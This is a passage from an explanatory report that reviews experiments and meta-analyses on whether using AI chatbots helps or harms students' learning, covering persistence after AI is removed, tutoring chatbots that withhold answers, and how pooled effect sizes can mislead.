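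This is a serious problem for the claim in the Greek headline that AI use creates an illusion of learning. In this experiment, students overrated AI most when they had not just used it, and a single session seems to have corrected them. But AI didn't reduce these students' learning, so they had no loss to overlook. The Turkish pupils did learn less, and on average they don't seem to have noticed. An illusion may be more likely when AI gives students finished answers to the problems they are supposed to practise. The two experiments can't settle that because their tasks and questions differed, and neither followed students long enough for them to see a run of bad marks.

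### Why a student might not notice

The "sense of fluency" arises because people judge how well they know something partly by how easy it feels. A chatbot's clear solution is easy to follow, but in an exam the student has to choose the first step herself, which she has never practised.

Effort can mislead people in the opposite direction. Strömberg and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and others, in which students in active classes had to work on problems instead of listening and at first took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. Students who make this mistake may also feel that they learn better with a tool that removes the effort.

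A finished assignment can also look like proof of mastery, and for a long time it was reasonable evidence of it. Among the Chinese pupils who didn't use AI, those with better homework marks also did better in exams. But among AI users with above-average homework marks, higher homework marks tended to go with lower exam marks. As their homework marks rose from the average to 20% above it, the time they spent fell from 62 minutes to 43. Parents and teachers who judged these pupils by their homework would have mistaken those who were learning least for the strongest pupils.

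The Turkish results fit this explanation only in part. GPT Tutor's users had by far the best practice scores and were the ones who overrated their exam performance. GPT Base's users also had better practice scores than the control group but did not rate themselves any higher, perhaps because they knew they had copied. To separate the two causes, researchers could vary how easy an explanation is to read while keeping its content the same, and separately vary whether students see a high homework mark before predicting their exam result.

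The slow decline in China may also have hidden the problem. A pupil's exam marks took about six months to reach their lowest level, so it is hard to connect the fall with a habit that began in the spring. Teachers usually see one subject, and a fall that large in a single subject is fairly common, appearing in about 4% of the monthly records of pupils who didn't use AI. For the county as a whole, Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the average exam score by only 3.4% in the two school years up to June 2024. By June 2025 the loss was 9.9%, mainly because many more pupils had started using AI.

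### Metacognitive laziness

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. It includes planning how to approach a task, checking whether one has understood it and deciding what to go over again. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), Fan and colleagues coined a term for leaving this work to AI.

Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 117 university students to do a writing task with ChatGPT, a human expert, a set of writing-analysis tools, or no extra support. The students with ChatGPT improved their essays the most, but they did not gain significantly more knowledge of the subject than the others and were no better at applying it elsewhere. The groups also differed in how often and in what order they planned, checked and revised. The researchers suggested that ChatGPT might encourage students to depend on it and skip some of this self-monitoring.

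In the experiment, students wrote better essays without learning more. The researchers interpret the cause as "laziness", which is rather moralising, since a student with a good adviser at hand has less reason to check everything herself. Laziness also differs from an illusion of learning, because a student who never checks her understanding is less likely to discover a gap but may still suspect one. The low reflection scores that Choudhuri and colleagues found among heavy AI users could be a sign of the same habit.

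*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) applies the same worry about metacognition to researchers. Its authors compare AI to cramming, which can produce a good mark the next morning but very little a month later. They argue that some research pays too little attention to the difference between performing well and learning, and give as an example a meta-analysis that pooled 69 studies of ChatGPT and similar tools under the heading of "student learning". They also cite a study in which AI helped undergraduates give each other better feedback, but much of the improvement disappeared when the researchers took the AI away.

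## Effort and skill after AI is taken away

The MIT committee described students falling back on AI "at the first hint of struggle". This is a claim about persistence, the willingness to keep working at something difficult, rather than about knowledge. A student may still know how to add fractions but give up when the numbers get awkward, and a poor exam mark won't show whether she has lost the knowledge or the persistence.

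Liu and colleagues ran the three experiments that come closest to testing the claim. They gave people a chatbot for about ten minutes, took it away, and counted how many of the next few problems people solved and how many they skipped. The experiments test whether people who have just had help give up sooner without it. This isn't quite what the committee described, since participants could no longer fall back on the chatbot.

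### Fractions and reading passages

In the first experiment, about 350 people worked through twelve fraction problems of increasing difficulty. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned some of them to use a chatbot that could see each problem and would give the full answer on request. Everyone then did three more problems without help. One of the three was

(2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 = 11/12 × 3/5 = 11/20

which had also been one of the twelve practice problems, so people had met it only minutes earlier. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right, so someone who skipped earned the same money in less time.

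People with the chatbot did better during practice. Once it was gone, they solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more.

The second experiment repeated the fraction task with 667 people and added a pretest of three easier problems. In the third experiment, 201 people answered SAT-style reading questions. Each question gave two short texts, for instance on whether esports are sports, and asked how one writer would respond to the other. The AI group could use GPT-5 for five questions and then answered three without it. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or got the pretest question wrong, which left 168.

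| Test without AI | Solved | Skipped | Tried but got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, after using AI | 78% | 7% | 15% |
| Fractions, control group | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Reading, after using AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Reading, control group | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The fraction figures are from the second experiment and cover only people who solved all three pretest problems. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

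In the reading test, the gaps in solving and in skipping were both 0.42 standard deviations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, gives about the same figure for the loss in unaided performance across all three experiments. A loss of that size is about 0.4 of a question on a three-question test.

About half of the gap in reading came from skipped questions and half from wrong answers. In fractions, most of the gap came from wrong answers, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance, both among these stronger participants and in the second experiment as a whole. The reading result also depends on few people. A skip rate of 8% among 85 people is about 20 skipped questions, so at least 60 of them skipped nothing. When Liu and colleagues left out the two lowest scorers in the AI group, its skip rate fell to 6%, still significantly higher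 than the control group's. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people did worse after losing the chatbot, but weaker evidence that they gave up sooner.

### Asking for hints and asking for answers

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues told the AI group that they could ask for hints, answers or full solutions. The later loss was concentrated among people who asked directly for answers. They did worse than everyone else, including the control group, and worse than they had done in their own pretest. People who asked for hints did not show the same harm. Liu and colleagues treat this as a tentative sign that a chatbot that guides people might be safer.

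This conclusion can only be tentative, because people chose for themselves what to ask. Someone who wants to finish quickly is more likely to ask for the answer and also more likely to rush or skip the test. The pretest helps a little, since it shows that the people who asked for answers weren't simply bad at fractions from the start. But each pretest problem took one operation, such as 3/5 + 1/4, while two of the three test problems took more, so some drop in scores from the pretest to the test would be unsurprising.

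A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), has the same weakness. Participants could request AI help in the middle phase but not in the last. In the last phase, those who had requested help solved 3.42 items a minute, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who had not. The help may have made them slower, or slower solvers may have been more likely to request it.

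### Why people did worse

Liu and colleagues think that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers. If a chatbot finishes every problem in seconds, one that takes two minutes by hand starts to feel unreasonably long. Each problem people give the chatbot makes the next one feel like more work, so the habit would strengthen itself. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who haven't worked alone are worse at judging what they can do, and may give up on problems they could have solved.

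A simpler explanation is that the AI group had less practice. The control group had just worked through eleven or twelve fraction problems by hand, while some of the AI group had mostly been reading answers. The experiments don't rule this out, because a chatbot that gives instant answers also takes away practice. Two results suggest it isn't the whole explanation. The gap also appeared in reading, and nobody becomes a much better reader by answering five questions, although the control group may have got used to that type of question. And if the answer-seekers had only lacked practice, they should have failed to improve, but they got worse. Adding a group that got the same answers after a two-minute wait would help separate the explanations, because its members would miss the practice without learning to expect instant help.

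People might also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool, or put off by a change on the screen. For the second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the control group a panel of tips and removed it before the test. This controls for the change on the screen but not for the annoyance, because losing a few tips is hardly like losing a chatbot that will do the work. The AI group at least knew from the instructions that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems.

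The two groups could also have differed in who stayed to the end. If people without AI found the fractions tedious and left, those who remained would be better at fractions or more patient than the average AI user. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the people who had solved every pretest problem, 143 with AI and 140 without. The seven-point gap in solving remained, so a difference in initial skill is unlikely to explain it. However, the pretest didn't measure patience, and a difference in patience would be a bigger problem for a study of persistence.

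The experiments are strong evidence that using a chatbot that gives answers for ten minutes can lower performance immediately afterwards, but they don't show that changed expectations are the reason.

### A month of judging fake news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) is a four-week study of 67 people from the United States and Britain, with an average age of 40. The researchers work at MIT's Media Lab, as Kosmyna does, and presented the study at a conference in April 2026.

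Each participant did three sessions, two weeks apart. They first judged four news items alone. Each item was a picture with a headline, and two were real while two were AI-generated fakes. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with Google search, and the researchers instructed it to persuade people of the right answer. They had tested it on 55 items beforehand and dropped the six it got wrong, so it was reliable, unlike the chatbot in the Wharton experiments.

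Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when people had the chatbot. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, which is the source of reports that people became 15% worse at spotting fake news. The whole decline was in recognising fakes, while accuracy on real news hardly changed.

Both measurements behind the 15-point fall came just after people had talked to the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a fall from before the study started. The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting skill. Accuracy on these judgements fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so skill may not have declined at all. Rani and colleagues conclude that people partly recovered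 between sessions, and that the drop measured after the chatbot conversations may have come from short-term dependence or tiredness.

More seriously, the study had no control group. People judging similar pictures for the third time, for a flat $8 a session, may take less care. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that a group doing the same sessions without AI would help identify the cause. Without that comparison, the study is fairly good evidence that a month of conversations with a reliable chatbot didn't teach people to spot fakes, but poor evidence that it made them worse at it.

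About a quarter of the participants went from doubting the chatbot to saying that it had taught them something. The researchers contrast this with falling scores, which would make the participants' belief a kind of illusion of learning. But the fall they cite is the average for the whole group, not for that quarter. How they sorted people by attitude also looks unreliable, since they use the same participant, with the same quotations, as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

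### Chatbots that tell and chatbots that ask

Danry told MIT News that people are more likely to become reliant on AI that "tells" them the answer, while AI that "asks" questions is better at getting them to learn. He called this a trade-off between speed and effort. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* makes the same contrast and adds that giving the answer immediately was associated with worse judgement later.

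Everyone used the same chatbot. Rani and colleagues did not control how much it told people things or asked them questions, and this varied between conversations. They had an AI model sort the conversations into 21 strategies, then calculated how each strategy correlated with accuracy on fakes. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

Guiding questions correlated with lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.18) and higher accuracy on new items afterwards (0.29). So questions seem to hinder people at first and help them later, but the 0.29 is only just statistically significant, and with dozens of correlations a few will be significant by chance. The strongest correlation (0.46) was with the accuracy of the judgements people made before talking to the chatbot in each session. The researchers read this as possible learning from earlier weeks, but it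 could equally mean that people who were already good at spotting fakes had conversations with more questions in them.

Not all of the chatbot's questions looked helpful. People tended to do worse on the new items when it asked how confident they were, and this correlation (−0.42) was stronger than the one for guiding questions. Danry's distinction is plausible, but the Turkish school experiment supports it better than his own study does, because the researchers there decided which classes got hints and which got answers.

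### Developers learning a new library

The participants in these studies were mostly using skills they already had. In January 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reported a randomised trial in which people had to learn something new. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has no obvious interest in finding that AI hinders programmers.

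The experiment involved 52 software developers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that printed each passing second while the rest of the program kept running. Half of the developers had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone could search the web and was told to work as fast as possible. All the developers then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

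According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect is large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The control group learned more even though four of its members ran out of time on the second program, which everyone with AI finished.

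The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Developers without AI had more errors to debug, a median of three compared with one in the AI group. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which was the subject of the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors themselves. This fits the idea of productive struggle, though they didn't test it by varying the number of errors.

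The developers in the AI group seem to have had little illusion about how much they learned. They rated their learning lower than the control group did, and some wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But the Turkish pupils who did worse after using a plain chatbot showed little sign of noticing. The developers may have been better judges because they were experienced, or because they had just taken a quiz that exposed the gaps.

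### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
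| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by the number of people in each, the first three patterns average about 33% and the other three about 69%, slightly above the control group. So half of the AI users appear to have learned as much as people without AI, and the whole loss came from the other half.

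The two people with the highest scores had the assistant write the code first, much like those who handed over everything, and did their thinking afterwards, which doesn't fit the committee's description of the problem. The four who kept asking it to fix their code spent the longest and learned the least. If these patterns are typical, how soon someone turns to AI matters less than whether they then work out why the answer is right. Typing out the assistant's code by hand was not enough, since people who did so scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

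But the 24 people were sorted into six groups of two to seven, so the differences between those groups could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also notes that the patterns don't establish a causal link. The developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been stronger programmers who didn't need it to write their code. The overall gap between the AI group and the control group is much more reliable, because people were randomly assigned to those groups and the gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how fast people had completed a warm-up task.

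Programming students who used AI showed a similar loss two days later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who didn't. Those without it worked nearly twice as long on one of the tasks and scored higher on a quiz, both immediately afterwards and 48 hours later. At first, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the AI users. After two days the figures were 65% and 45%, but the share of AI users who couldn't recall any line had risen from 24% to 41%.

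### People who used AI when told not to

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the control group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway. The researchers warned the next group more firmly, but about a quarter still used it. They then moved to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings before running the main trial.

These people were paid a flat fee and probably wanted to finish, so their behaviour doesn't show how students would act, but it is still a striking example of the temptation the MIT committee described. Similar behaviour could also affect the results of other online experiments. Liu and colleagues asked their control groups not to use AI, but anyone who ignored the request during practice could have kept using it in the test, which would make the control group look better at working unaided than it was. People who had an official chatbot had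 less reason to open another one. There is no particular sign that this happened, and widespread cheating would probably have left fewer wrong answers in the fraction test, but the possibility is a reason for caution about small gaps between the groups.

### From one sitting to a semester

The effect on students could be smaller or larger than the effect on these participants, who were adults paid to do fractions online. Participants lost nothing by skipping a problem, but students lose marks for skipping an exam question, so they would probably try harder in an exam. Homework is more like the experiments, because a student who gets a chatbot to do her problem set may receive the same mark in less time, just as the participants received the same pay.

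The developers are a better comparison for learning, because Trio was new to them and the quiz covered what they had just been doing. They also worked under time pressure, like students near a deadline. But most had a degree and years of programming experience, and nobody's job depended on knowing Trio. A first-year student has fewer related skills to fall back on when the AI's code fails. Unlike the developers, she also has weeks to notice and fill gaps in her knowledge before the exam.

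Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use. They worry that small losses could accumulate unnoticed for years. Their results fit equally well with a slump that is gone by the next morning, and the partial recovery between sessions in the fake-news study gives some support to that possibility.

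A study of chess training suggests that missed learning lasts longer. According to Knowledge at Wharton, learners who could get AI advice whenever they liked fell behind, and they were still behind in tests weeks after the training ended. Hamsa Bastani, who also worked on the Turkish experiment, said the students knew that using the advice was bad for them but clicked for it anyway when they reached a difficult position. This behavior is close to what the MIT committee meant by "cognitive surrender", but the students were not under an "illusion of learning".

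How people practise may matter more over several years than whether they use AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The site can't stop people from using AI, but the international contests that its best users enter are supervised and ban it. Yao interprets the records as showing that people who use AI alongside their own practice are more likely to qualify for those contests than people who use it to replace practice. The study is observational and its subjects are unusually committed programmers, so it is weak evidence about students taking one required course.

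The American data from the mathematics platform ALEKS cover ordinary students over nearly three years. According to FutureEd, signs of AI use grew steadily on problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot, but disappeared when students were supervised. If students had lost the ability or the will to work through a problem, that should have shown up under supervision too. But supervision gives students a reason to try, so the data can't rule out some loss of persistence. They suggest that much of the change depends on having access to a chatbot.

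## Studies in which AI improved learning

Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics at Harvard, built a chatbot that was meant to teach, whereas most of the experiments so far gave people one that would finish the task for them. In autumn 2023, they and their colleagues tested it on 194 students in Physical Sciences 2, Kestin's course for life sciences students.

In the first week, one group of students learned about surface tension from the chatbot in their rooms while the other learned about it in class. The next week the groups swapped for a lesson on fluid flow. The students took a short test before and after each lesson. Because everyone learned both ways, the result can't be due to stronger students all having been in the chatbot group.

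Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that students averaged 4.4 on the test after the chatbot lessons and 3.6 after class, and that they learned about twice as much with the chatbot. This is consistent with an average of about 2.8 before the lesson, which would make the gains 1.6 and 0.8. An economics lecturer's blog post, *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), gives the difference in scores as 0.63 standard deviations after the researchers allowed for students' earlier results in physics. The chatbot lessons also took less time than the class, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*.

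The chatbot did better than a well-taught class, which is a more demanding comparison than most because many studies compare AI with very little. Kestin doesn't lecture much. His students work on problems together, get feedback, and receive explanations after they have struggled for a while.

It is less clear that the AI itself made the difference. Students with the chatbot also worked alone and at their own pace. The researchers think this was part of the advantage, and a good workbook would allow it too. Someone supervised the sessions over Zoom, so students could not easily stop working. Students took the tests straight after the lessons, and in October 2025 Kestin said that research on how much they retained was still under way.

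Kestin doesn't think the result supports using ordinary ChatGPT. In Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (2025), he says that giving a class ChatGPT with no guidance tends to lower test scores because many students let it do their thinking.

### Hints instead of answers

A tutoring chatbot, like the one in the Turkish experiment, is usually an ordinary language model with hidden instructions and some course material added. Kestin's team gave theirs the correct solutions and the feedback he had planned to give in class. They told it to write no more than a few sentences at a time, reveal one step at a time and never give the full solution in a single message. They also told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

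Suppose a student wants to know how much faster water flows where a pipe narrows to half its diameter. An ordinary chatbot will probably tell her that it flows four times as fast and explain why. She can read the answer in ten seconds and hand it in.

A tutoring chatbot holds back the answer and asks the student to try first. Asked how much faster water flows where a pipe narrows to half its diameter, she might say "twice as fast". This mistake shows that she is thinking about the pipe's width instead of its area. The chatbot can then give a hint aimed at that mistake, such as asking what happens to the area of a circle when its diameter halves. The area falls to a quarter, and the same amount of water has to get through every second, so it must flow four times as fast. If she is still stuck, the chatbot gives her another hint.

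Once the student has the answer, the chatbot changes the problem to check whether she understood it. If the pipe narrows to a third of its diameter, the water flows nine times as fast, and a student who only memorised "four" will get this wrong. The hints keep the problem within reach, as productive struggle requires, and the last question could reveal an illusion of learning before the exam.

None of this works if the student doesn't want it to, because she can keep asking for hints until only the arithmetic is left, or open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

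Some experimental evidence suggests that this kind of design matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes list six experiments in which researchers randomly varied how they steered learners' use of the same AI tool. In four, steering people towards learning raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four is the Turkish school experiment, in which the tutoring chatbot prevented a loss but didn't beat the textbook. The largest difference came from an experiment with 95 undergraduates reviewing construction engineering. Those who followed a structured sequence of prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students who had only lecture slides, while those who used the AI without that structure scored 0.09 higher.

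The other two experiments found no benefit to learning. At the Technical University of Munich, beginners in programming did a 90-minute exercise with a tutoring chatbot, with ordinary ChatGPT or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but a supervised test without AI showed that neither had learned more than the group that worked alone. At the University of Nottingham, 572 students had a short lesson in Esperanto and then practised. Written advice on using ChatGPT for learning led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

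Holding back answers therefore looks like a fairly good way to avoid the learning losses that a plain chatbot can cause. It is less certain that a student with a tutoring chatbot will learn more than one who studies in the usual way.

### Ordinary ChatGPT, a week later

Contractor and Reyes's own experiment shows that a chatbot doesn't need special instructions to be useful. This was the essay-writing experiment in which students underestimated their test scores, whether or not they could use AI. The 211 participants, undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont, studied unfamiliar subjects such as gene editing. Each student in the AI group had an ordinary ChatGPT account, and about two-thirds of them used it.

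On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had not had access to AI averaged 56.3%, and access raised scores by 7.2 percentage points. On a surprise test a week later, students who had not had access averaged 50.0%, and the gain from AI was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. The AI group also wrote somewhat better essays, this time without AI.

The gain on the first test may be slightly too high, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but the result there is less certain, because a gap at least that large would turn up about 7% of the time even if AI made no difference. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot needn't reduce learning, and weaker evidence that it produces a lasting gain.

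Both groups spent almost the same time on the task, but students with access to AI spent less of it writing and more reading and looking things up. Most of the Chinese pupils, by contrast, used AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall, because students in the laboratory had little else to do with the time they saved.

The researchers also read the chat logs. Of the students who used ChatGPT, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations; 9% had it do the writing for them; and 27% did both. Essays from the 9% were rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but the essays they wrote a week later without AI were no better than anyone else's. This resembles the pattern among the developers who delegated their coding, though 9% of about 70 users is only six people.

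### Schools in Sierra Leone and Nigeria

Students at Harvard and Middlebury have good teachers and small classes to fall back on. A school with few qualified teachers might gain more from a chatbot, or it might lack the support that makes one useful.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half the mathematics classes in each year group at twelve junior secondary schools. For eight weeks, teachers of those classes were to use Guided Learning, the tutoring mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half their lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked through it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons.

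The Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a final mathematics test taken without AI, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to very large for a school programme. Google was evaluating its own product, but it registered the analysis in advance, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

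In the chat logs, Gemini mostly behaved like a tutor. About 76% of its messages contained guiding questions and 2% gave direct solutions. Pupils seldom pressed it for answers, which is unsurprising because they worked in pairs in a classroom and had no homework mark to gain.

Pupils who were already good at mathematics benefited more. The effect grew by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier skill, so a pupil one standard deviation below average would be expected to gain only about 0.06 standard deviations. Google & Fab AI say this is the opposite of what they want. They also call the teachers' role essential. The trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of working in pairs with a tablet in a carefully planned lesson.

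A World Bank trial in Nigeria had a similar result. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, first-year senior secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot to learn English over six weeks, guided by teachers. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations. Their combined scores, which also covered knowledge of AI and digital skills, rose by 0.31, but the programme taught those two subjects directly. The researchers chose participants at random from volunteers, so the result applies to pupils who wanted to take part. The twelve 90-minute sessions took place after school, so the AI group had up to 18 extra hours of teaching, and the same time with a teacher and a good textbook might also have raised scores.

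### An hour with a tutor

Researchers can separate the effect of the chatbot from that of extra teaching by giving another group the same hour with a person. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *StudentBench* with 2,383 people, mostly students, preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The researchers work at Handshake AI, part of a company that runs a careers platform for students.

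Participants took a practice test and then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the GRE. Then they took a second test without help. Former GRE writers created new questions for both tests, so the AI models could not have seen them in training. The tutors knew which questions a student got wrong on the first test but never saw the second.

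AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and two more correct answers out of 27. The average gain with AI was 0.6 points smaller than with human tutors, well within the margin of about 4 points that Northcutt and colleagues had set for treating the two as equivalent. The two were also equivalent on the mathematical section alone, but the data did not establish equivalence on the verbal section.

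The comparison with human tutors is more informative than the one with unrelated videos, since people who spend an hour on test preparation should outscore people who spend it watching those videos. The experiment had no group that studied alone with a book, and it tested everyone immediately. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI stops people learning. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session, compared with the researchers' reference price of $75 an hour for a human tutor.

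### What a pooled effect means

These trials differ in subject, length and almost everything else. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, and to do that researchers first have to put them on a common scale. They usually divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the spread of the scores:

*g* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*

Here *M*₁ is the average with AI, *M*₀ is the average without it, and *s* is the standard deviation. If the AI group averages 70, the control group averages 60 and the standard deviation is 15, then *g* is 10/15, or about 0.67. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the AI group would score higher than about 75% of the control group. The researchers then average *g* across the studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

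The improvement is often quite large. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT’s impact on student learning outcomes*, pooled 35 experimental studies with 4,193 participants and found an effect size (*g*) of 0.67, which they call moderately positive. The studies appeared between 2022 and 2024, and their outcomes included non-cognitive skills, so the figure doesn't reflect only test scores. Doo and Park (2026), in *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT’s Influence on Learning Achievement*, also found a moderate benefit, from 22 publications. For mathematics, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), which is updated as new studies appear, estimates an effect of 0.50 after allowing for the possibility that disappointing results went unpublished, with a wide range of 0.00 to 0.72.

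In programming, the average effect on learning is much smaller. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of learning with 1,069 participants and found a pooled effect of 0.14. The confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47, so it is unclear whether AI helped on average.

Although the average effect is near zero, at about 0.14, Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the effects follow a bell curve, AI would lower learning in nearly 40% of settings and raise it in the rest, sometimes by a lot. A teacher therefore can't tell from the average whether AI would help her own class.

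Liu and Aleisa, who pooled studies of college students, found larger benefits when students were taught how to use AI than when they used it unguided. This is consistent with the trials of tutoring chatbots. But courses that plan how students should use AI are probably more carefully planned in other ways too, which may explain some of the difference.

In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published one of the most widely read papers of this kind, a meta-analysis that found ChatGPT benefited students' performance and higher-order thinking. The journal, part of the Nature Portfolio, has since retracted it, as 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* reports. The *Retraction Note* is dated April 22, 2026. The retracted paper is not the one by Wu and colleagues, which has a similar subject and title.

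### When the test allows AI

The main objection to these averages is that many of the studies don't measure learning. In some, students still have AI when they take the final test, so a high score may only show that the chatbot can answer the questions. The researchers who compared AI use to cramming criticized the meta-analysis of 69 studies for this. In other studies, the AI group gets more teaching, newer materials or a more enthusiastic teacher, while the control group carries on as before.

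An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem with assisted tests. Suppose AI reduces learning, and ten equally weighted studies each have a control group that averages 60 with a standard deviation of 15.

| Studies | Final test | Average with AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | AI not allowed | 57 | −0.2 |
| 3 | AI allowed for the AI group | 72 | +0.8 |

The pooled effect is

(7 × −0.2 + 3 × 0.8) / 10 = +0.1

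All seven studies that tested students without AI found a loss, but the average across all the studies is a small gain. With these effect sizes, the average is positive when more than a fifth of the studies allow AI during the test.

The table's split of seven and three comes from the real programming studies pooled by Maier and colleagues, three of which let the AI group use AI in the final assessment. Of everything the researchers examined, this difference best explained why results varied (*p* = 0.007). The effects in the table are made up, so they aren't evidence that AI reduced learning in the real studies. The example illustrates why a reader should ask whether the final test allowed AI before trusting a pooled effect.

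A test taken with AI measures how well students perform with its help, not how much they have learned. Allowing AI in exams may still be a good policy for some courses. Kestin thinks students should be able to use it like a calculator, since that is how they will work later.

Contractor and Reyes left those studies out by searching for randomised trials in which students took an unaided test and the control group had no AI. They found 14, not counting their own. The pooled effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That is less than a third of the figure from Wu and colleagues, but it isn't small by the usual standards of education research.

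Among the 14 trials, the largest gains tend to come from small studies, several of them in medicine and dentistry. ChatGPT users scored 0.52 standard deviations higher in a study of 70 dental students in Cyprus, and 0.67 higher in a study of 187 students in Wuhan. Results were weaker in the four largest trials. Students gained about a quarter of a standard deviation in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, there was no clear effect in Nottingham, and in Turkey there was a loss or no effect, depending on the chatbot. Small studies that find little or no effect are less likely to be published, so the true average may be below 0.19.

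Contractor and Reyes's rules deal with assisted tests but only partly with unequal teaching. Their 14 studies include the Nigerian programme, which gave students extra hours after school. They also counted only studies of students. That is sensible for a question about students, but it excludes two of the better-designed experiments that found losses, by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin, because the participants were adults.

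Even so, these trials make it hard to defend a general claim that AI use stops students learning. In most of them, though, researchers or teachers decided when students used AI, for how long and on what task. The Chinese pupils made those decisions themselves, usually at home and with homework to finish.

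## What MIT recommends and what other institutions have done

The MIT committee wants instructors to decide, in every course, when students may use AI and for what, and to tell them why. MIT's leaders had asked for a policy on AI use, but the committee concluded that a single rule would be too strict for some courses and too permissive for others. A poetry seminar and an architecture lab have different reasons to use or avoid AI. A first-year student still learning the basics needs different rules from a doctoral student speeding up a literature review in a field she knows well. The committee therefore recommended neither a ban nor general adoption.

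Cutts (2026) wrote in *Five takeaways from the MIT report on AI in higher ed* that the committee offered no AI policy and had produced "something more like a manifesto". MIT's provost, chancellor and chair of the faculty wrote that the committee had fulfilled its charge. Both descriptions are partly true, because the committee wrote a menu of policies for individual courses but no rule for MIT as a whole.

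### Deciding first what students should learn

The committee's principle of "augmentation not automation" means that AI in a course should help a student do better work. If AI automates the work, she doesn't learn what doing it would have taught her.

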